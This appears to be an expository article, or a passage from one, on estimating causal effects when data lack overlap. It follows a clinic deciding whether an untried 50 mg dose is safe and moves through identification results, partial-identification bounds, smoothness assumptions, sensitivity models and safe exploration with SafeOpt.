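$$3-0.1\,(4u^3-3u),\qquad u=\frac{\text{score}-80}{20}.$$

This curve stays within 0.1 percentage points of 3% for all scores from 60 to 100, but reaches 12.9% at a score of 20. With scores spread evenly above the cut-off, the hospital would need about 470,000 patients on 50 mg for an 80% chance of telling the two worlds apart. The paper's general guarantee also requires many patients. The number needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error requires at least 16 times as many.

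A curve that bends sharply just below 60 would fit the hospital's records as well as any polynomial does. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested with data of this kind, so an analyst can't choose a method by checking which assumption holds.

### What a causal graph can supply

Another way to state assumptions is to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. A missing arrow is the stronger claim, because it rules out a direct effect. In 1995 Judea Pearl published the do-calculus, three rules for using such a graph to turn questions about interventions into formulas that can be computed from ordinary records. The notation $P(y\mid do(x))$ means the probability of $y$ if everyone were made to take $x$. Researchers later proved that the rules find a formula whenever the graph permits one, but these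 proofs usually assume strict positivity, meaning that every combination of observed values has some chance of occurring.

*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the rules fail without this assumption. It can be illustrated with two drugs that doctors always give together or not at all. Each drug may affect one of two symptoms, and a hidden factor affects both symptoms. The symptoms match (both present or both absent) with probability 5/9 among patients who get neither drug and 4/9 among patients who get both. In one model the second drug causes the drop, and in the other the first does. If doctors gave only the second drug, the symptoms would match with probability 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the other.

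A program that applied the do-calculus to this graph would report the effect as identifiable. Its formula is

$$P(y_1\mid x_1,x_2)\,P(y_2\mid y_1,x_1,x_2),$$

which requires the results of patients who got only the second drug, and there are none.

Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, prove that this problem is general. If a treatment influences an outcome along a path that no other treatment interrupts, a causal graph and records can't identify the treatment's effect unless the analyst also assumes that every value of the treatment has a positive probability. So no graph can make up for the absence of 50 mg from the clinic's records, because whatever the dose directly affects might respond to 50 mg in any way.

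*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that an unidentifiable effect can become identifiable if the analyst has more specific knowledge, for instance that a hidden factor stops mattering in certain situations.

Most formulas need less than strict positivity. In *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024) allow each rule of the do-calculus to be used only where the probabilities it relies on are positive. For the usual adjustment, which averages results over groups of patients, this requirement reduces to ordinary overlap.

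Two formulas can be correct for the same graph but need different data. Suppose doctors choose the dose by age alone, and age affects harm only through kidney function. An analyst can then adjust for either age or kidney function. If nobody over 80 got 50 mg, adjusting for age fails. But if every level of kidney function includes some younger patients who got 50 mg, adjusting for kidney function works, and the estimate covers the over-80s too. This relies on the graph having no direct arrow from age to harm. If old age makes 50 mg more dangerous in some other way, the estimate is wrong for the patients who never got that dose.

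In another of their examples, known as the napkin graph, even less overlap will do. Suppose the kind of referral $w$ affects the ward $r$, the ward affects the dose $x$, and the dose affects harm $y$. Some hidden factors link the referral with the dose, and separate ones link it with harm. The formula is

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\frac{\sum_w P(y,x\mid r,w)\,P(w)}{\sum_w P(x\mid r,w)\,P(w)}.$$

It needs only one ward that accepts every kind of referral and sometimes gives 50 mg, even if patients with some kinds of referral never get that dose there. Hwang and colleagues also provide an algorithm, Identify+, that returns a formula and conditions under which it is valid.

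With these results, 50 mg need not have been used as widely, but somebody must still have used it. A clinic whose own records contain no patients who received 50 mg needs another kind of evidence.

### Separating treatments that always come together

Sometimes people have taken the action only along with something else. Women who have an operation during pregnancy also have an anaesthetic, and in 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that prolonged or repeated anaesthesia late in pregnancy might affect the child's brain. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, tried to find out whether the anaesthetic alone does harm. They used records from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covering 31,494 children whose mothers had their appendix or gallbladder removed while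 pregnant and 14,307,152 whose mothers did not. No mother had an anaesthetic without surgery, so the usual remedies for poor overlap would have discarded all the data.

They turned to a method that James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed in 2010, which treats surgery and anaesthesia as separate causes:

$$\text{surgery}\to\text{complications}\to\text{disorder}\leftarrow\text{anaesthesia}.$$

The graph omits two arrows. Surgery affects the child only through complications that the researchers measured, such as infection, bleeding, a long hospital stay or an early birth. The anaesthetic doesn't affect those complications. With $A=1$ for mothers who had surgery, $M$ for complications and $C$ for the mother's background, the risk under anaesthesia alone is

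$$\sum_{m,c}P(Y\mid M=m,A=1,C=c)\,P(M=m\mid A=0,C=c)\,P(C=c).$$

This takes the children whose mothers had surgery and reweights them, so that complications become as common as they were among the other mothers.

Pitts and colleagues estimate that anaesthesia alone raises the risk of a behavioural or emotional disorder by age 10 by 13% (95% confidence interval 10% to 16%). Surgery adds 2%, and the two together raise the risk by 16%. The large sample makes the interval narrow, but it doesn't justify leaving arrows out of the causal diagram. If surgery raised the risk by 13% through a path the researchers didn't measure, such as inflammation or painkillers, the estimated effect of anaesthesia would disappear. Every mother who had surgery also had a disease that made it necessary, and that disease may affect the child directly. Pitts and colleagues describe their main assumptions as strong and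 don't claim to have fully solved the problem.

The clinic could use the same method if another hospital gives 50 mg only together with a steroid. Suppose 40% of patients on both drugs have high blood sugar. Serious harm occurs in 20% of those with high blood sugar and 4% of those without it, or 10.4% overall. Among similar patients on neither drug, 5% have high blood sugar. If the steroid affects the risk of serious harm only by raising blood sugar, and the clinic's drug doesn't affect blood sugar, then 50 mg without the steroid would harm 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8% of patients. But if the steroid also protects the heart, 50 mg alone could be much more dangerous, even though the hospital's records would look the same.

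### Experimenting on a different variable

Researchers who can't experiment on an action may still be able to experiment on something it affects. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl studied this possibility in 2012 under the name z-identifiability. Kivva and colleagues define the problem as finding the effect of a variable $X$ from ordinary records and experiments on a set of other variables $Z$.

In a simple case, the drug does serious harm only by raising the level of potassium in the blood:

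$$\text{dose}\to\text{potassium}\to\text{harm}.$$

Suppose a hospital once gave 50 mg and measured potassium afterwards, but never followed the patients up. It found high potassium in 45% of them. Separately, a trial took patients with high potassium and chose at random which of them would get treatment to bring it down. Serious harm followed in 10% of those whose potassium stayed high and in none of those whose potassium returned to normal. Writing $z$ for the potassium level, the clinic can combine the two sources:

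$$P(\text{harm}\mid do(50))=\sum_z P(z\mid 50)\,P(\text{harm}\mid do(z))=0.45\times10\%=4.5\%.$$

Neither source recorded harm in anyone who took 50 mg. The trial also made patients safer, but a trial of 50 mg might endanger them.

The formula assumes the dose has no other path to harm. It also assumes that patients whose potassium rises on the drug are no more vulnerable to high potassium than anyone else, and that the hospital's reasons for giving 50 mg had nothing to do with potassium. The clinic can partly check these assumptions at the doses it gives. If 10%, 20% and 40% of its patients have high potassium at 10, 20 and 30 mg, the formula correctly predicts harm in 1%, 2% and 4%. But a drug that affects only potassium at 30 mg may also damage the heart at 50 mg.

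The hospital's potassium measurements are essential, because no experiment on potassium could show how much 50 mg raises it. More general versions of z-identifiability have the same limit. Kivva and colleagues give an algorithm that works with any collection of experiments and finds an answer whenever one exists, but their proof assumes strict positivity.

### Using variation that nobody planned

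A policy with no randomness may still lead to varied results, because people don't all respond in the same way. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) use this variation in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* to evaluate systems that show people ranked lists of products or videos. Large companies often show a given user one fixed ranking, so the log has no overlap with a policy that would rank the items differently. But users click on only some items, and the company sees what follows each click, such as a purchase.

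Their method weights each item by its chance of getting a click under the new policy, divided by its chance under the old one. In their example, the old policy always shows three items in the same order. The new policy shows that order only 10% of the time, so ordinary weighting has no data on rankings that make up the other 90%. The click probabilities, however, are all positive:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
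|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click, old policy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a click, new policy | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Weight | 0.69 | 0.78 | 2.40 |

If a click on item 3 leads to a purchase worth 10 on average, the old policy earns 0.20 × 10 = 2 per user from that item. Multiplying by 2.4 gives 4.8, the amount the new policy would earn per user from it.

Tanaka and colleagues prove that the method is right on average if every item that users might click under the new policy has some chance of a click under the old one, and if what a user does after clicking doesn't depend on the other items in the list. They report much lower bias than with earlier methods in simulated and real data. However, the proof uses the true click probabilities, which a company has to estimate. If the ranking is fixed, the company never observes how often the same user would click on item 3 at the top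 of the list, so it needs a model to estimate this. The method can't evaluate an item the old policy never showed, because that item gets no clicks.

In the clinic example, the dose a patient actually swallows plays the role of the click. Suppose one patient in 200 on 30 mg misreads the label and takes 50 mg. Among 11,800 patients, about 59 would make this mistake, as many as would have taken 50 mg in the cautious trial the clinic wanted to avoid. The clinic records only the prescribed dose, so it would need a blood test or a count of leftover tablets to find these patients. It would also have to assume that people who misread labels are as healthy as everyone else. If they are older and frailer, their results could make 50 mg look dangerous when it isn't.

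### Borrowing results from other places

Other hospitals may have given 50 mg on purpose. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) study how to evaluate a policy in one place, or domain, using records from several. Local records alone leave out actions that nobody has tried there, while pooling all the records ignores the differences between places. Their method, COPE, groups the target domain with similar ones and replaces overlap with a weaker condition, which is that for each action in each situation, somebody in the group must have had a chance of taking it.

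COPE first predicts results with a model. It then measures the model's errors on actions taken anywhere in the group and uses them to correct the predictions for the target domain. If $q^k(x,a)$ is the true average result of action $a$ in domain $k$, $\hat q^k(x,a)$ is the model's prediction, and $T$ is the target domain, the estimate is right on average when

$$\hat q^k(x,a)-q^k(x,a)=\hat q^T(x,a)-q^T(x,a)$$

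for every domain in the group. The model may be wrong about each hospital, so long as it is wrong by the same amount at all of them. Natsubori and colleagues don't expect this to hold exactly in practice. For an action that is new to the target domain, local data can't test it, because nobody there has observed $q^T(x,a)$.

The researchers tested COPE on data from a video-sharing app in which 1,411 users had watched almost all of 3,327 videos, so they knew the right answers. They picked 30 videos as actions and created ten domains with different mixes of users and 100 records each. COPE pooled the target domain with the three domains whose average results were most similar to its own. The researchers then removed up to 80% of the actions from the target domain's log, and repeated each test on 200 sets of records. COPE had the lowest error throughout, and removing actions hardly affected it.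 When the target domain had only one record per action on average, the best rival's mean squared error was 6.79 times as large as COPE's. COPE also did well when the target domain's policy was deterministic for about 70% of users.

These results are encouraging for recommendations, but the test conditions favored the method. The domains had different users and different ways of choosing videos, but any given user responded to a video the same way in every domain. Hospitals can differ in ways that change the effect of a dose, such as how quickly nurses notice the first signs of harm.

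Suppose another hospital sees serious harm in 3% of patients at 30 mg and 3.9% at 50 mg, while the clinic sees it in 4% at 30 mg. If the clinic's rate is one percentage point higher than the hospital's at every dose, it would be 4.9% at 50 mg, just within the clinic's limit. If it is a third higher at every dose, it would be 5.2%, and the clinic should not give 50 mg to everyone. Suppose the hospital's rates are also 0.75% at 10 mg and 1.5% at 20 mg. The clinic's rate is then a third higher at all three doses they share, which favours 5.2%, but the ratio could still change between 30 and 50 mg. If the clinic assumes only that its rate at 50 mg is between one and one and a half times the hospital's, that rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to about 5.9%.

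## Bounding the harm when it cannot be pinned down

The comparison with the other hospital gave the clinic a range of possible rates instead of a single number. The economist Charles Manski published the basic method for working with such ranges in 1990. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), he advises researchers to ask first what the data show without any assumptions, and then what each assumption adds. Otherwise, he warns, researchers who make different assumptions about the same data will reach different conclusions and have no way to settle the dispute. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) likewise recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range.

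### What the records show on their own

The rate of harm at 50 mg is an average over two groups, the patients who got the dose and the patients who didn't:

$$P(Y(50)=1)=P(Y=1\mid A=50)\,P(A=50)+P(Y(50)=1\mid A\neq 50)\,P(A\neq 50).$$

The records give every term on the right-hand side except how often 50 mg would have harmed the patients who didn't get it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that Manski's bounds come from setting this rate first to 0 and then to 1.

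At the hospital, 3.2% of patients got 50 mg and suffered serious harm, 40.3% got 50 mg without serious harm, and 56.5% got 30 mg. If 50 mg would have seriously harmed nobody in the last group, the rate of serious harm from giving everyone 50 mg is 3.2%. If it would have seriously harmed all of them, the rate is 59.7%. The two explanations that fit these records give rates of 4% and 16%, which must fall inside this range because the bounds allow for any reason the doctors may have had for their choices. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out that Manski's bounds don't require unconfoundedness.

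These bounds can be wide, because their width always equals the share of patients who didn't get the dose. Adding patients narrows the range only if it raises the share who get 50 mg. At the clinic nobody got it, so the range runs from 0% to 100%. For an outcome of 0 or 1, bounds on the difference between two treatments always span 100 percentage points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that they often include zero, in which case they don't show which treatment does more harm.

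### Adding assumptions one at a time

Suppose for now that the clinic's software chose doses using only information in the records, so that the rates of 1%, 2% and 4% hold for patients in general. Suppose also that a higher dose never does less harm than a lower one, an assumption economists call monotone treatment response. Then the rate at 50 mg is at least 4%, but it could be as high as 100%.

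This assumption is reasonable for a toxic drug, but it could fail if "serious harm" includes complications of the illness that a higher dose would prevent. Similarly, *The identification power of smoothness assumptions in models with counterfactual outcomes* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) limits its analysis of job training to the first 40 weeks because earnings might not keep rising with very long training.

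The upper end comes down only if the clinic limits how fast harm can rise. Writing $r(d)$ for the rate at dose $d$, a smoothness bound, also called a Lipschitz bound, requires

$$|r(d)-r(d')|\le L\,|d-d'|.$$

Let $L$ be 0.002 per mg, so each extra milligram changes the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. A dose of 50 mg is 20 mg above the highest dose in the records, which has a rate of 4%. The rate at 50 mg is therefore within 4 points of 4%, or between 0% and 8%. The other doses give no tighter limit. Starting from 20 mg, the rate could reach 2% + 6% = 8%, and starting from 10 mg it could reach 9%.

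The table adds a policy that gives 50 mg to a random 30% of patients and 30 mg to the rest.

| Assumption | Harm at 50 mg | Harm under the mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 2.8% to 32.8% |
| Harm never falls with dose | 4% to 100% | 4.0% to 32.8% |
| $L$ = 0.002 per mg | 0% to 8% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Both | 4% to 8% | 4.0% to 5.2% |

The mixed policy has narrower ranges because most of its harm is already known. The 70% of patients on 30 mg contribute 0.7 × 4% = 2.8 percentage points, and only the risk to the other 30% is uncertain. However, the average can obscure the risk to the patients on 50 mg, which might still be 8%.

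If both assumptions are right, the software's estimate of 16% is wrong, and the clinic has found this out without giving anyone the dose. But the range from 4% to 8% includes the clinic's limit of 5%, so it doesn't settle whether to use 50 mg. The same assumptions would clear a smaller increase, since the range at 35 mg is 4% to 5%. (All these figures ignore sampling error. With 10,000 patients at each dose, the range for 50 mg would be roughly 3.6% to 8.4%.)

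### When the data cover only some patients

The data often cover an action in some situations but not in others. One of the hospitals gives 50 mg to everyone with a kidney score of 60 or more and to nobody else. If the rate of harm is a polynomial in the score, these records determine the rate for the remaining patients. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) assumes only that the average result changes smoothly from one kind of patient to another, and obtains a range rather than a single value.

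For a single action, let $\pi(x)$ and $\pi_0(x)$ be the chances that the target and logging policies take it in situation $x$, and let $\mu(x)$ be its average result there. Khan and colleagues split the action's contribution to the target policy's value into two parts:

$$E\big[\pi(X)\,\mu(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_0(X)>0\}\big]+E\big[\pi(X)\,\mu(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_0(X)=0\}\big].$$

The first part comes from situations with overlap, so inverse-probability weighting can estimate it. The second part comes from situations without overlap. To find its lowest possible value, they give each patient $i$ an unknown rate $t_i$ and solve

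$$\min_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,\pi_0(x_i)=0}\pi(x_i)\,t_i$$

subject to $|t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j)$ for every pair of patients, and $t_i=\hat\mu(x_i)$ wherever $\pi_0(x_i)>0$. Here $d$ measures how much two patients differ, and $\hat\mu$ is a model fitted to the patients who could have received the action. The method never uses the model's predictions for anyone else. Maximising the same sum gives the highest possible value.

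Both problems are linear programs, which computers solve routinely, but the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of patients. In the worst case, a general solver needs on the order of $n^5$ steps, or $10^{20}$ for 10,000 patients. Khan and colleagues prove that there is no need for a solver, because the answer to the first problem is

$$t_i=\max_{j:\,\pi_0(x_j)>0}\big\{\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big\}$$

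for each patient without overlap. The second problem has the same solution with a minimum and a plus sign. This takes about $n^2$ steps, or $10^8$.

The formula works because patients without overlap never tighten each other's limits. Suppose 50 mg harms 3% of patients with a score of 60, and the rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per point of score. The rate is then at most 4% at a score of 50 and 5% at a score of 40. Calculating the limit at 40 from the limit at 50 also gives 5%. If patients differ in several respects, the distance through an intermediate patient may be longer than the direct distance, but by the triangle inequality it is never shorter, so it can't give a tighter limit. The formula still works, with a small change, if the outcome must lie between 0 and 1. It can fail if the analyst assumes both smoothness and monotonicity.

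The estimated bounds converge slowly. With $d$ continuous measurements per patient, their mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and Khan and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 8 times as many patients with one measurement and 128 times as many with five. Manski's bounds require only 4 times as many, because they don't depend on estimating $\mu$ at particular points.

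The slow rate also rules out the standard confidence intervals. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) avoids a related difficulty by replacing the sharp cutoff between adequate and inadequate overlap with a gradual transition, which makes the bounds somewhat wider but easier to estimate.

Khan and colleagues assume smoothness across situations, whereas the dosing example assumes it across doses. Their method therefore needs some patients who got 50 mg. The clinic has none, so the range would go back to 0% to 100%. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* allows for gaps in both situations and doses by measuring distance in patient characteristics and treatments together.

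### Tests on yeast and news

Khan and colleagues tested their method on two datasets for which they could check the answer. The first contained 1,299 records from a study of yeast. Each record had eight measurements between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of four classes. The action was to guess the class, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The target policy drew its guesses from a model's predicted probabilities. The logging policy did the same but never guessed a class with a predicted probability below 5%.

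The researchers drew samples of various sizes 10,000 times each, and counted how often the range came within 0.01 of containing the true value.

| $L$ | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

At 4,000 records, the fitted model never changed faster than $L=2$ allows, so an analyst would have had no warning that the limit might be wrong. At 10,000 records, the model broke this limit in about 89% of samples, which left the linear program without a solution. Part of this difference probably comes from the fitting method, which flattens the model more when data are scarce. Setting $L=5$ works better, but it is a very weak assumption because it allows the expected reward to go from 0 to 1 when a single measurement changes by 0.2.

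On a simplified version of the yeast data, the researchers found that an earlier method designed for choosing policies gave ranges 43% to 58% wider than their own.

The second test used records from an hour in 2009 when Yahoo's front page showed 16,628 visitors articles chosen at random. The researchers discarded some records to simulate a more selective site, where visitors whose value for one characteristic was above a cut-off of 0.5 could see any article and the rest saw only articles from the more promising half. They then asked how many clicks a lower cut-off would bring. With a cut-off of 0.25, 16.8% of the records lacked overlap, and with a cut-off of 0.4, 4.3% did.

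The model's own predictions overestimated the clicks. With $L=1$, the ranges were 73.5% narrower than Manski's for the lowest cut-off and 91.5% narrower for the highest. For larger values of $L$, the ranges consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from the random data. The method therefore gave useful answers, but only a few clicks were at stake, whereas a clinic that chose too small an $L$ could injure people.

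### Where L comes from

Data can only set a minimum for $L$. That minimum is the steepest slope in the records, because a smaller $L$ would contradict results that the clinic has already seen. Between 20 and 30 mg, the rate rises by 2 percentage points, or 0.002 per mg. The table above uses this value of $L$, so its ranges are the narrowest that the records allow. If harm keeps doubling with every 10 mg, it rises by an average of 0.006 per mg between 30 and 50 mg. The clinic excluded the feared rate of 16% by assuming a smaller $L$, and no patient's result supports that assumption.

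The clinic can see how risky this is with a masking test, which hides a known result and tries to predict it. Suppose it hides the results at 30 mg. The steepest remaining slope is 0.001 per mg, between 10 and 20 mg. With $L$ = 0.001, the rate at 30 mg is at most 2% + 1% = 3% judging from 20 mg, and at most 1% + 2% = 3% judging from 10 mg. The observed rate is 4%. (With 10,000 patients at each dose, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With 100, it would be a good one.)

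So an $L$ of 0.001 is too small. The test is also evidence against setting $L$ to the steepest slope seen so far, because that would have failed the last time the dose went up by 10 mg. An $L$ of 0.002 passes, but only because the clinic chose it after seeing the result at 30 mg. Even a much larger $L$ that passed easily would have shown only that harm rises no faster than $L$ allows up to 30 mg.

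The same thing can happen across patients. In one of the two worlds that fit the records of the hospital with the kidney cut-off, the rate of harm at 50 mg never changes by more than 0.045 percentage points per point of score among the patients who got that dose. If the hospital used this as $L$, it would conclude that the dose harms at most 4.9% of patients with a score of 20, but the true rate in that world is 12.9%.

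*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) also uses the slopes among patients with good overlap as a guide, but then gradually raises $L$ to see how the conclusion changes. Larger values give wider intervals that contain the truth more often. In simulations, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* found that nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 97% of the time when $L$ was half its correct value, and 93% of the time when it was a quarter. Coverage was therefore fairly robust to setting $L$ too low, but nobody knows the correct $L$ outside a simulation.

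Sometimes outside knowledge provides a limit. In Kim and colleagues' example of a factory that processes raw material, an extra kilogram of input can't add more than a kilogram of output. In other cases, they say, choosing a limit involves some subjective belief. For the effect of schooling on wages, they allowed each extra year to raise pay by about 20% at most, because earlier research had put the average effect near 9% and almost certainly below 20%. For job training, they set the limit at one and a half times the gain in employment per week estimated in a randomised study. A drug company might have similar figures for related drugs, though a related drug can have a different toxic dose.

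Khan and colleagues suggest that the analyst first decide what a policy must achieve, then work out the largest $L$ that would guarantee it, and finally judge whether that $L$ is plausible. If the clinic gives 50 mg to a random share $s$ of patients and 30 mg to the rest, the overall rate of harm is at most $4\%+20\,s\,L$. To guarantee a rate below 5% with $s$ = 30%, $L$ would have to be at most 0.0017 per mg, which the clinic's records already rule out. With $s$ = 10%, $L$ could be as high as 0.005. That value is consistent with the records, but the true $L$ would exceed it if harm keeps doubling.

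A pesticide study shows how much can depend on this choice. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* examines whether less exposure to neonicotinoids, one class of pesticide, would have reduced the risk of high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. Women exposed to one class were usually exposed to others too, so cutting neonicotinoids alone by 20% would put nearly half the women outside the combinations in the data. The standard analysis relies on its model's predictions for those women and finds a lower risk for every cut from 8% to 20%. When the analysis instead lets the risk vary by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation, close to the steepest slopes in the data, its intervals include zero effect for every cut of 12% or more.

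### Thresholds

A smoothness bound is least reliable when harm has a threshold. Suppose the liver can break down the drug up to 40 mg, and any more accumulates in the blood. The rate of harm might then rise slowly to 5% at 40 mg and jump to 60% just above it. The clinic's records at 10, 20 and 30 mg would be the same as they are now. The masking test would give the same result, and with $L$ = 0.002 the clinic would still conclude that 50 mg harms at most 8% of patients.

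A larger $L$ doesn't solve this. If the rate climbs from 5% to 60% within 1 mg, $L$ has to be at least 0.55 per mg, and the range at 50 mg is then 0% to 100%. Assuming only that the curve is continuous, with no limit on its steepness, doesn't help either. Manski explains that continuity means doses near 30 mg have rates near 4%, but it doesn't determine whether 50 mg counts as near. He adds that when a model fails outside the range of the data, the failure is "inherently not detectable" from those data.

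To rule out a threshold, the clinic needs to know how the body handles the drug. A blood test that showed the drug starting to accumulate at 30 mg would be more useful than another 10,000 records of who was harmed.

### Hidden confounding

These calculations assume that the harm rates at 10, 20 and 30 mg apply to patients in general. If doctors chose doses for unrecorded reasons, the 4% rate at 30 mg may hold only for patients like those who got it. Kim and colleagues therefore apply the smoothness bound separately to the patients who got each dose. Suppose a third of the clinic's patients got each dose. With $L$ = 0.002 and harm that never falls with dose, 50 mg would harm between 1% and 9% of the patients who got 10 mg, between 2% and 8% of those who got 20 mg, and between 4% and 8% of those who got 30 mg. The average harm rate across all patients would be between 2.3% and 8.3%, compared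 with 4% to 8% without hidden confounding.

Knowing whether doctors tended to give a dose to more or less vulnerable patients can narrow the range a lot. At the hospital where 43.5% of patients got 50 mg, the dose harmed 7.4% of them. If the doctors tended to give it to the more vulnerable, it would harm at most 7.4% of all patients if everyone got it, and Manski's range of 3.2% to 59.7% shrinks to 3.2% to 7.4%. If they tended to give it to the less vulnerable, the range is 7.4% to 59.7%.

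A marginal sensitivity model instead limits how strongly hidden reasons can have affected the choice. With two doses, it assumes that a patient's true odds of getting 50 mg, given everything that influenced the doctor, are within a factor of $\Lambda$ of the odds estimated from the records. At this hospital the estimated odds are 0.435/0.565 = 0.77. With $\Lambda=2$, the true odds lie between 0.385 and 1.54, so each patient's chance of getting 50 mg was between 28% and 61%. Under inverse-probability weighting, each harmed patient then counts as between 1.65 and 3.6 patients, which puts the overall rate between 5.3% and 11.5%. This range excludes the 4% and 16% rates from the two earlier explanations, although both explanations fit the records. To include both rates, $\Lambda$ would have to be at least 5.2. Like $L$, $\Lambda$ is a judgement that the records can't confirm.

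These models can't help the clinic with 50 mg, because the odds of getting that dose there are zero whatever $\Lambda$ is. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, derives bounds that also apply to doses nobody got. Alongside the limit $L$ on how fast harm changes with dose, there is a second limit, $C$, on how much the groups who got different doses can differ in their response to the same dose. For patients who got dose $x'$, the rate of harm at dose $x$ is at most

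$$\min_s\big\{\mu(s)+L\,|x-s|+C\,|x'-s|\big\},$$

where $s$ runs over the doses in the data and $\mu(s)$ is the observed rate at $s$. Averaging over the groups gives the upper bound, and a similar formula gives the lower one. Kim and colleagues had combined the same two limits, but for each group they considered only $s=x$ and $s=x'$. Zhang proves that using every available dose gives the narrowest range that the two assumptions allow.

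In simulations with hidden confounding, Zhang's ranges always contained the true average and were about 19% narrower than Kim and colleagues'. In a test based on data from a stroke trial, they were only about 1% narrower. Ranges from an adaptation of Khan and colleagues' method, which assumes no hidden confounding, contained the true average in only 4% to 14% of cases. A marginal sensitivity model gave narrower ranges than Zhang's in the simulations, but Zhang had used the true answers to set that model's $\Lambda$.

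Hidden confounding also weakens the masking test. Part of the rise from 2% at 20 mg to 4% at 30 mg may have occurred because the patients on 30 mg were frailer, so the clinic can conclude only that $L$ and $C$ add up to at least 0.002 per mg. Zhang's formulas put the harm at 50 mg between 1.0% and 5.3% if both are 0.001, and between 0% and 8% if $L$ is 0.002 and $C$ is zero. The clinic's records fit both pairs of values equally well. To choose between them, the clinic would have to know why its patients got the doses they did.

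## Moving towards the unknown by safe steps

The smoothness bound shows that the rate of harm at 50 mg is between 0% and 8%, so the clinic can't tell whether that dose exceeds its limit of 5%. At 35 mg the rate is at most 5%, so the clinic can give that dose to some patients, measure how often it does harm, and calculate new bounds. Learning theorists call this safe exploration. The learner tries only actions that it has certified as safe enough, which make up its safe set, then uses the results to update its bounds and certify more actions.

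If the clinic knows the rate of harm $r(d)$ at dose $d$, and harm rises by at most $L$ = 0.002 per mg, the highest dose it may try next is

$$d+\frac{5\%-r(d)}{L}.$$

| Dose | Harm measured there | Room below 5% | Highest dose it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 4.0% | 1.0 points | 35 mg |
| 35 mg | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 39 mg |
| 39 mg | 4.4% | 0.6 points | 42 mg |

If harm then stays at 4.4%, the clinic can go on to 45, 48 and 50 mg. It will have corrected a false alarm without giving anyone a dose that harms more than 5% of patients. If harm instead keeps rising by 0.05 percentage points per mg, as it did between 35 and 39 mg, 50 mg is still barely safe at 4.95%, but the steps get shorter. The clinic would have to measure harm at eight doses instead of three, from 42 mg upwards, before it could certify 50 mg.

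The value of $L$ may also be wrong. If the rate of harm doubles with every 10 mg, it is 5.7% at 35 mg. This exceeds the clinic's limit, but by much less than the 16% at 50 mg. A rate above 5% at 35 mg would also show that $L$ is too small, though the clinic would need about 7,000 patients on that dose for an 80% chance of establishing this.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. Each option $x$ has an unknown average reward $f(x)$, which the learner can measure only with noise. The learner searches for the option with the highest average, but it must never try one whose average is below a threshold $h$. The clinic could score each dose by the percentage of patients who escape serious harm and set $h$ to 95%. The learner also needs a value for $L$ and a seed set $S_0$ of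 options already known to be safe.

SafeOpt models $f$ as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the rewards of two options are related, and so how smooth the curves are. After each measurement, the model gives every option an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The true average should lie in the interval $\mu\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$, where $\beta_t$ sets the degree of caution. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. With $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ for the lower and upper ends, and $d(x,x')$ for the distance between two options, each round has four steps:

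1. Certify every option $x'$ for which some option $x$ in the old safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. These options form the new safe set $S_t$.
2. Find the expanders. These are the safe options that might certify something new if their reward turned out to be as high as $u_t(x)$.
3. Find the possible maximisers, which are the safe options whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end in $S_t$.
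4. Try the expander or maximiser with the widest interval, and update the model.

Suppose the clinic has certified doses up to 35 mg but has not yet given that dose. The 10 mg dose is not an expander, because even if it never harmed anyone, that would certify doses only up to 35 mg. The 35 mg dose is an expander, because harm at that dose could be as low as 3%, which would certify doses up to 45 mg.

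The search for expanders matters because options at the edge of the safe set often look unrewarding. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the most promising certified option. The simpler rule did worse on average across 100 random functions, each with 100 starting points, because it sometimes ignored poor options at the edge and never found the better ones beyond them.

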